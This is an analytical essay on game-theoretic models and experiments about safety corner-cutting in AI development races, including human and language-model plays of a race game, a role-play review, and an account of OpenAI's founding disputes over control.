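The harm done by information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states, so that the one with the lower score can still finish first. They found that publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only if small leads are highly decisive. When luck plays a larger part, openness mainly lets states discover that they are far apart, so they compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he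 had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

### Seeing a rival stop

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety levels once and simultaneously, so none can respond to what another does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) removes this restriction. In it, two firms advance a dangerous technology, and each can stop at any time but cannot restart. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep earning money from what they have built.

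If the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does. When each sees the other's decision immediately, a firm can stop first, knowing that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too, so the race ends by a definite point. If the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Faster detection is not always better in this model either. Each firm may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is very low, both race until a disaster occurs. At an intermediate level of trust, both might stop immediately, but somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop. If detection is faster still, both might again stop immediately.

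A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. It considers only equilibria in which firms respond to the current state of the race. If the danger is low, the only such equilibrium is racing. If the danger is high, firms hold back without government coercion. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm that defects can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

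These results concern whether a rival has stopped rather than how capable it is, so they do not contradict Armstrong and colleagues. A leader who learns that a rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners, but learning that the rival has stopped gives the leader a reason to stop too. Ideally, a coalition would let inspectors confirm that members are keeping their promises without revealing exactly how capable each one is. This may be hard to arrange, since an inspector who can tell whether a laboratory has secretly advanced will usually also learn how far.

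Members could also share the discoveries themselves. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact is self-enforcing in some cases, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for certain sizes of the gap between the two. The leader gets something in return for sharing, unlike in the free sharing that narrows a lead in Armstrong's model.

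### Sharing the winner's profits

Even if rivals cannot become friends, they may be able to reduce how much the loser of the race loses. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI developers promise to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong's race model.

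Let τ be the share of the prize that firms pledge. Let d measure how little they care for the causes that receive it, from 0 if a donation is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. A safe victory is then worth 1 − τd to the winner, and (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d) to each loser. The firms behave as if their enmity had fallen from e to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

For example, suppose two firms have µ = 1, an enmity of 1 and d = 0.2. If they pledge half of the prize, their effective enmity falls to 0.56, the risk of disaster drops from 67% to 45%, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36. If they pledge all of it, neither has a reason to cut corners, so the risk falls to zero and each firm's expected payoff rises to 0.8.

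Bova and colleagues found that this holds in many kinds of race. In the case they treat as typical, with two firms, µ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, both firms gain from pledging everything if d is at most about 0.4. The more dangerous the race, the less the firms need to like the good causes. In some dangerous races, they would sign even if they would rather a rival kept the profits than see them go to those causes. To prevent free riding, the clause would take effect only if every competitor signed.

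Firms can also agree on a clause after they know who is ahead. Without a pledge, the earlier leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.4. If d is 0.2, a pledge of 65% is enough to let it take full precautions, and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87. Bova and colleagues concluded that firms would rarely want to withdraw from a clause once they learned each other's capabilities.

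That conclusion is too optimistic for a leader with a comfortable advantage. Such a firm could take most or all precautions without the clause, so the pledge costs it money and adds little safety. In the typical case just described, suppose both firms have pledged everything and d is 0.2. The leader gets 0.8 under the clause, but would get more than 0.8 without it whenever its lead exceeded 0.4. By the model's formulas, this happens in 64% of races. The pledge is therefore easiest to make before anyone knows who will lead, but many leaders would later regret it.

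Firms might also be able to escape their pledges. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a huge windfall could gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it, so the commitment problem remains. A smaller pledge would at least give the leader less reason to break it.

### When the most reckless player sets the danger

Armstrong's model assumes that only the winner's machine can cause a disaster. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the economist Mattias Polborn instead assumed that all the competitors use their technology and that any one of them can trigger a catastrophe that harms everyone.

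Each of N players decides how loosely to control its technology. Looser control makes the technology stronger in the contest, but beyond an unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe. The overall danger therefore depends on the player with the loosest controls. Each player's payoff is −1 for a catastrophe, 0 for losing the contest and π for winning it. Polborn's motivating example is the Manhattan Project, where some feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than any chance of ending humanity, which amounts to setting π at 0. He later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million.

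In any equilibrium where players do not randomise, they all choose equally loose controls. A player who is more careful than the loosest one gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it relaxes its controls to match. The most caution the players can sustain together depends only on the one who values winning most, because that player is the first to be tempted to loosen its controls further. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to choose the loosest possible controls, because no player can reduce the danger alone once the others have done so.

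In Armstrong's model, the two strongest teams could make the world safer by merging, even if a weak and reckless team refused to join. The same merger would not help in Polborn's model, because the most reckless team sets the level of danger for everyone.

Polborn also found that two players are the worst possible number, provided that nobody values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. A player who develops the technology alone has no reason to take any risk, because there is nobody to beat. Suppose that winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe (π = 0.1), that doubling a player's strength multiplies its weight in the contest by eight, and that the danger grows steadily as players loosen their controls. The best equilibrium then has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two players, 6.1% with three and less than 5% with five.

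A more decisive contest is much more dangerous. Polborn calculates each player's weight in the contest by raising its strength to a power α, which was 3 in the last example. At α = 30, two players have a 42% chance of catastrophe even though neither values winning very much. Polborn's formula gives 21% for ten players, but it only rules out gains from loosening controls slightly. A player who loosened them by a tenth would win about two times in three and come out ahead, so the players could not stay at that level. The best equilibrium has a risk of about 34%. The danger still falls as players join, but much more slowly than under the formula.

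### Why the models disagree about numbers

The two models disagree because they differ on what a competitor loses by cutting corners. In Armstrong's race, recklessness hurts a team only when it wins. If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that cuts its safety slightly gains the same extra chance of victory however many rivals it has, but it suffers the added danger only 1/n of the time. Adding teams therefore reduces the expected harm to a team from its own recklessness. In Polborn's contest, a player who loosens controls more than everyone else can kill itself whether or not it would have won. That risk hardly changes as more players join, but a small increase in strength is less likely to beat all of them.

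Emery-Xu and colleagues found a related effect when they let the losing state's conduct also affect the risk. The more the loser's precautions mattered relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race became, because part of the benefit of each state's caution went to the other.

Polborn has since co-written a model in which more competitors make the race riskier. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, reported by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a firm that quits would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by the others,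 so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

This suggests that merging firms would help, but not that cutting their resources would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when there are only a few firms, giving each more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. When there are more firms than the critical number, extra resources raise the risk. They also found that a cautious public project could make the race safer in some circumstances, even though it adds a competitor.

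In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimated how the number of laboratories might affect the chance of catastrophe. In the model, each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of a commercial prize, but the extra danger falls on all the laboratories, and each counts only its own part of the loss. Gan took the starting figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies race through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The model gives a 53% chance with two laboratories and 81% with four or five.

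These figures depend on how danger grows with the number of laboratories. Gan's main version keeps the total danger constant at a given speed and divides it among the laboratories, so each one's share shrinks as others join. If every laboratory instead carries a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others join. Total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five, because there were more sources of danger.

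### What happens if only some hold back

Gan also compared an agreement that binds every laboratory with restraint by only one. If all three laboratories adopt the speed that is best for them jointly, the dangerous period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. If only one does so, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls only to 57%, so one laboratory's restraint achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the agreement would.

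The size of these gains depends on the assumed 75% risk, so it is not a forecast. When Gan started from a 25% risk, the common rule reduced it to about 4%. That reduction of 21 percentage points, rather than 69, is still large but gives a sceptical laboratory less reason to accept years of delay.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is more hopeful. When one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory is worth without it, and by speeding up if the prize is small. A laboratory that hopes to lead by example would need to know which case applies.

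A promise alone would not sustain Gan's common rule, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed down. Publishing every capability discovery immediately would remove this temptation, because each laboratory's research would speed up all of them equally. But Gan notes that real laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read the discoveries too.

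A joint project would remove the same temptation. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), compares separate firms with firms that maximise their joint profits. Separate firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, especially if their systems are technically alike. But they may also wait too long, each hoping to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk itself. A merged project could correct either mistake, so it would not always release AI later than separate firms would.

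## Repeated races: what models and experiments show about holding back

In Armstrong's model, each team sets its precautions once. Real laboratories decide again with every new system, and they can see some of what their rivals did last time. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race of many rounds to find out when developers would hold back. Researchers have since had people and language models play a version of it.

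### One round, and a whole race

Two developers race to complete W steps, and in every round each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe developer pays a cost c for precautions and advances one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1, so it can finish in W/s rounds. Each round, they also share an income b from their existing products, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish gets a large prize, B, which they split if they finish together.

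A developer's payoff for one round is:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Plays SAFE | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Plays UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

Han and colleagues mostly used c = 1, b = 4 and s = 1.5. With these values, two safe developers earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each. If only one cuts corners, it earns 1.5 × 4/2.5 = 2.4 and the safe one earns 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6. If both cut corners, each earns 2. A developer therefore earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, and two developers that cut corners earn more than two safe ones.

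The drawback comes later. A developer that always cuts corners has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and the risk is proportionally lower for one that does so less often. Suppose that the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 safe rounds. Averaged over the rounds, the payoffs are:

| | p = 60% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 51 | 51 |
| Both reckless | 30.8 | 7.7 |
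| Reckless against careful | 61 | 15.2 |
| Careful against reckless | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 60% and a stag hunt at 90%. At 20%, two reckless developers would average 61.6 each, more than two careful ones would.

Han and colleagues therefore divide short races into three zones. Below a risk of 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here, both developers gain if both cut corners. Above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, careful behaviour spreads without any help. Between the two, everyone would be better off careful, but recklessness spreads. The upper limit is the risk at which the two habits do equally well against an opponent who is equally likely to be careful or reckless. Ignoring the small round incomes, a careful developer gets 50 against a careful opponent and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless developer gets 150 or 75, multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the risk. The limit is therefore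 the value of p at which 50 = 225(1 − p).

These thresholds depend on dividing the prize by the number of rounds. Two reckless developers finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so a prize of 5,000 each counts as 75 per round instead of 50, as if they could start another race in the time saved. That may suit a company with a stream of products, but the Singularity would happen only once. Over the whole race, two careful developers get 5,100 each and two reckless ones get 5,133 × (1 − p), so mutual care is better at any risk above about 0.65%. Recklessness would still spread at risks of up to about 66%, so the dilemma zone is much larger than in Han and colleagues' figures.

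### Short races, long races and retaliation

If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the regular income matters more. Han and colleagues included a chance that someone exposes an unsafe developer, who then loses that round's income. If this chance is 50%, a developer facing a reckless rival earns 1.8 by being careful and 1.5 by being reckless. Exposure can therefore keep developers careful in a long race. In a short race, exposure hardly matters because the reckless developer still wins the prize, so a regulator has to control speed directly.

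Retaliation also works better in a long race. A conditional player starts safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. Against a reckless rival in the short race, it falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. Like the victim in Fearon's gunfight, it can't retaliate effectively after the first betrayal. Copying raises its average payoff from 0.6 to about 2, but the winner's prize is worth 150 per round. The risk above which playing safe wins out falls only from 77.5% to 76.9%.

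In the long race, being half a step behind is almost no disadvantage. If nobody exposes unsafe work, conditional players hold out against reckless ones once the risk exceeds 25%, compared with 64% for players who are careful unconditionally. This result overstates the benefit of retaliation, because only a winner can suffer a setback in the formula. A conditional player who copies a reckless rival for hundreds of thousands of rounds and narrowly loses therefore runs no risk. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold for conditional players would be 50%.

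Han and colleagues concluded that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race. At a risk of 40%, for example, two reckless developers average a payoff of 1.2 per round and two careful ones average only 1, yet conditional players keep each other careful. They also analysed setbacks that hurt the other racers, but their measure of welfare counts only the developers, and people outside the race could reasonably object to a 40% chance of disaster.

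Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone in both kinds of race. In a short race, this happens because a larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless developer, who then beats all the careful ones.

### How the players learn

Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 players who race in pairs, compare results and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than working out their best move. If another player's average payoff is higher by d, a player adopts that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how much payoffs influence the choice. At β = 0, the probability is 50% whatever the payoffs. A gap of 10 raises it to 73% at β = 0.1, the value in most of the examples. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random. The researchers then calculated what share of the time each strategy prevails.

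This is a fair description of an industry in which many firms release many products and watch each other's results, but a poor one of a few laboratories approaching a single decisive success. At a setback risk of 60%, firms in a large population see recklessness fail about six times in ten and learn from the average, whereas five laboratories in one race see only one result. If the winner cuts corners and is lucky, the others learn that cutting corners works, but if it is unlucky, there may be nobody left to learn from the failure.

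Laboratory directors can also think ahead, so they may do better than imitators. At a risk of 70%, the short race is already a stag hunt, so two developers who trusted each other could both stay careful. The imitating population still becomes reckless at that risk, because careful players lose so badly when they meet reckless ones.

### Rewards, sanctions and well-connected players

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a short race in which careful developers can influence their rivals' speed. A punisher slows down any rival that cut corners in the previous round, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. Punishing also slows the punisher, but if the penalty is severe enough to stop both, punishers can hold out against reckless players throughout the dilemma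 zone. This result depends on there being only two racers, since a third could overtake both while they were stopped.

A rewarder instead helps careful partners go faster, perhaps by lending staff or sharing knowledge, and loses some speed by doing so. If this help adds 3 to the partner's speed and takes 1.5 from the helper's, rewarders can hold out against reckless players at any risk above 44%, while ordinary careful players need a risk above 78%. But free riders, who accept help without giving any, always do better than rewarders, so rewarders remain rare. Rewarders displace reckless players, free riders displace rewarders, and reckless players then return.

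When the risk is low, sanctions can suppress corner-cutting that would have benefited both developers. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions the stronger choice when the danger is clearly high. They treat lost innovation as the main mistake to avoid under uncertainty. If failing to restrain a dangerous technology could do irreversible harm, not knowing the danger is a reason to have sanctions ready.

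Who competes with whom can also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed players on networks where each raced only its neighbours. On a grid where each player had four or eight neighbours, the results hardly changed. On networks where a few hubs had many connections and most players had few, unsafe play fell at almost every level of risk, in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could steer a whole population by concentrating on a well-connected minority. That might work in the wider industry, where many small firms deal with a few large ones. But a handful of leading laboratories that all compete with each other have no hubs, so they resemble the fully connected population, where the dilemma is worst.

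### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the game on people online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them to play rival companies. Each round had the same payoffs as above (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2). A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

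Only winners, including those who tied, could suffer a setback, in which case they lost everything they had earned in the race. A winner's risk of a setback was the share of rounds they had played unsafe multiplied by the maximum risk for their group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players could see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

From the second round on, participants played unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. The 10% group, which they added later, played unsafe significantly more often than the other two. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

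The rules reward a small betrayal, which may explain why people took so many risks at 90%. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe get 59 points each, while two who are never safe can expect 6.8. But a player who is unsafe just once against a careful opponent wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10%, for an expected 99 points. Each player therefore has an incentive to get slightly ahead of a careful rival.

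The opponent's behaviour predicted a player's next move better than the level of risk did. In one analysis, the odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so. Some of this association may reflect pairs who were reckless throughout. The researchers' pre-planned regression allows for such differences between pairs. In that regression, the odds for a player who had just played safe were only about a third higher after an unsafe move by the opponent, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

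The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that laggards gamble, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing unsafe, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048) and only in the version of the analysis that accounted for first-round choices. For a player who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The effect is plausible, but this experiment does not establish it.

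### Language models in the same game

If language models played as people do, researchers could use them to simulate thousands of races cheaply. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven models with the participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 54% for its GPT-5.4-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

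For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also published the share of unsafe choices over whole races at each maximum risk. The first row below is what the imitation model predicts at its main setting, according to their reconstruction, and the second repeats the human results:

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
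| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The imitation model predicts that recklessness will fall sharply between 60% and 90%, but this did not happen among people. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better match by assuming that players pay very little attention to payoffs and often change strategy at random, but a model with that much noise explains less. The model also allows only four strategies, none of which takes account of who is ahead: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the opponent after a safe or an unsafe start. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closest to a sudden switch, since it played unsafe on nearly every move at 10% and on almost none at 90%.

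People and models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into just two. GPT-5.4-nano closely matched the human average, but its moves depended little on its opponent's previous move, which was the best predictor of what people did.

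The models were also easy to steer. Pham and colleagues told some of them to act as executives with different appetites for risk. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played.

Adding players had no consistent effect on how often the models played unsafe. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. These figures are a weak test of Han and colleagues' prediction about extra competitors, because the payoffs and instruction length changed along with the number of players.

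A model may also choose moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested for this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. More capable models may do much better, but a simulation is weak evidence about strategy until someone has checked that its models can track the game.

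### Two pounds and the last move

The participants stood to win or lose a few pounds. Laboratory directors have far more reason to be careful if they believe a mistake could kill everyone, and far more reason to hurry if they fear a rival will take over the world. The share of unsafe choices in the experiment therefore doesn't show how often laboratories will neglect safety.

The experiment's rules also differ from a real race in two ways. In the experiment, the loser was safe from any setback, so holding back guaranteed survival. In a race to the Singularity, a careful loser could die from the winner's mistake, which makes restraint less attractive unless the rival shows it too. Participants also never knew which round would be the last, so any betrayal could bring retaliation, whereas a laboratory about to finish may know that its next move is the last.

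The importance of the rival's latest move probably does carry over. In experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, too, many people cooperate with those who cooperate and punish those who do not. Laboratories could establish that pattern in the early rounds, while mistakes are still survivable. But cooperation in those rounds is weak evidence that a rival will cooperate in the final one, when the temptation to defect is greatest.

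### Role-play with a single ending

Role-play exercises are less controlled than experiments but come closer to that final round. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, all trying to develop AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, in secret if they wish. A facilitator decides the results, often by rolling dice.

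Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players came from AI companies, think tanks, universities and insurers, among others. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in or were training for AI development or governance.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and parties often defected. The facilitator could ask each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity would not. Defecting was harder when the parties had put more work into verification. Companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay over safety concerns, and no team took it.

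Negotiations that began only at the end usually failed. In the games that went well, players had usually changed course much earlier. They recognised the danger, built trust over several simulated years and then agreed on treaties with thorough verification. Some paused before anyone reached the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that each side often needed a guarantee that its system of government would survive, because a side that feared for its survival might attack to stop its rival.

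The reasons for the good endings are less certain than the players' choices. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, judged how well each policy worked and then wrote the review. If they believed that early treaties help, early treaties were more likely to help in their games. They also gave no exact count of agreements, and written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games.

The refusal to delay at the last moment is better evidence, because the players made that decision themselves. The format may partly explain it, since a team has little to lose by gambling when the session is nearly over and nobody will have to live in the resulting world. But ignorance of the dangers of advanced AI is an unlikely explanation, because many of these players already knew about them.

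## OpenAI: a coalition against one winner, and a promise to help a rival

In the role-play games, no team about to deploy the most advanced AI agreed to delay. In 2018, OpenAI promised to do something more demanding, which was to drop out of the race if a careful rival was close to winning. It had started in 2015 as an alliance of people who wanted to stop one particular rival from winning.

### Someone other than Google

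In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, the London laboratory run by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

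A month later he suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should govern it. The foundation would use the technology for the good of the world, and "the 5 of us would decide" what that meant when it was not obvious. Musk agreed to the whole proposal.

Musk's main motive was fear of DeepMind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that he wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He later told an interviewer that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. Hassabis took no part in these exchanges, and Musk's phrase is a hostile description. A friendlier one would be that a single laboratory with a long lead can be careful without losing the race,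 as the leader can in Armstrong's model.

Greg Brockman, an engineer and another of the founders, hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He thought that many AIs of about the same ability could keep any one bad actor in check, which is close to den Otter's hope for a peace among equals. Ilya Sutskever, a founder who had left his research job at Google to join, told Musk in January 2016 that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science, to which Musk replied, "Yup."

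OpenAI's founders agreed on who should not win the race and who should benefit from it, but they had hardly discussed who would be in charge if they won it themselves.

Starting a new laboratory was also a choice not to join the leader and try to make it more careful. In Armstrong's model, a team without rivals takes every precaution, so a second, hostile team creates a new danger. The newcomer still gains by entering, because it has some chance of winning, but someone who doesn't care which team wins is worse off. The founders would answer that a dictatorship run by the leader is a disaster for everybody, and if so, bystanders gain from the new entrant too. The whole case for OpenAI therefore depended on how bad a DeepMind victory would have been, and in their emails the founders expressed strong feelings about this but gave little argument.

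OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for staff from the day it launched in December 2015. That morning, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore all such offers.

### Who would hold control

By the summer of 2017, the founders had concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than they could afford. Sutskever guessed that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Donations could not cover that. According to company figures reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million, and all its other donors together gave just over $90 million. Brockman sketched a plan for the nonprofit to become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project, for which he wrote two question marks instead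 of a date.

A for-profit company has shares and a chief executive, so the founders now had to divide control. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive. A September 2017 message between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to Musk, described him as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%.

Musk's email that month was less extreme than OpenAI's summary of it. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". His investment round would carry the right to appoint four directors, and the other three founders would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 his four appointees would have a quarter of the votes. He added that if everyone else the founders had asked to join the board was truly against them, the founders should probably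 lose.

Musk's promise to dilute his majority by adding directors had a weakness. Each new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing ones, so any two members of a seven-person board could block an appointment. If Musk's four appointees stopped approving newcomers, he would keep his majority for as long as he liked.

Sutskever and Brockman saw the danger, though not this particular mechanism. On 20 September they told Musk and Altman, in an email headed "Honest Thoughts", that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had shown them that control was extremely important to him. They feared he would keep it as the company made progress, whatever he intended now. Musk had founded OpenAI partly because he thought Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. They shared that fear, and thought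 it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead.

Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. Founders in a coalition like this lose bargaining power as the project advances. At the start, each founder can threaten to wreck the project by walking out. Near the end, a founder who leaves may take valuable knowledge to a rival, but the machines, the money and most of the staff stay behind, and whoever controls them can carry on.

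Musk replied within minutes that this was "the final straw". He would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for them to create a start-up. They feared he would keep control he had promised to give up, and he feared they would take his money and leave. Both sides faced a commitment problem, even though the four of them had worked together for two years.

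Sutskever and Brockman did not fully trust Altman either. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that they questioned why he wanted to be chief executive and whether he had political goals, and asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that they had not pushed harder on control because the prospect of money in two or three years had influenced their decisions. Altman told Zilis afterwards that he had lost a lot of trust in them.

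The best remedy proposed was one Zilis recorded in August after talking with Brockman and Sutskever. They could accept Musk leading at first, but they wanted an ironclad agreement that power would be spread more widely after two or three years, whatever happened to the three other founders. The handover would happen on a fixed date without the controller's approval. The founders would have to agree to it early, while everyone was still needed and nobody knew how much control would be worth. The agreement would be much harder to enforce against someone who already had a superintelligence, so the date would have to fall well before then. Musk found the notes "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage the others to start their own company.

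In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed attaching it to Tesla. Brockman answered that OpenAI should expand on its own and keep the moral high ground. He wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". Musk resigned as co-chair the following month.

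### Three new rivals

Musk told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, which he thought was the only company that could raise enough money. In March 2023 he started xAI, whose stated purpose was to understand the universe.

The second split came in late 2020. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, which promised to prioritise safety. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that many OpenAI employees took this as a rebuke to Altman's approach. Sutskever stayed until 2024, then co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company intended to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not rush the work.

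Like OpenAI at its founding, Anthropic set out to be more careful than an existing leader. When Sutskever left OpenAI, he said he was confident that it would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial, and he did not publicly criticize its level of caution. Each departure turned colleagues into competitors and created more teams of nearly equal ability, which is usually the most dangerous arrangement in Armstrong's model.

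Anthropic trained an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but at first held it back for safety research. OpenAI had considered releasing its own chat assistant in March 2023, but instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the two companies' rivalry.

### The promise to assist

In April 2018, before any of these laboratories existed, Altman sent Musk a draft of the charter OpenAI planned to publish the following week. Musk replied, "Sounds fine."

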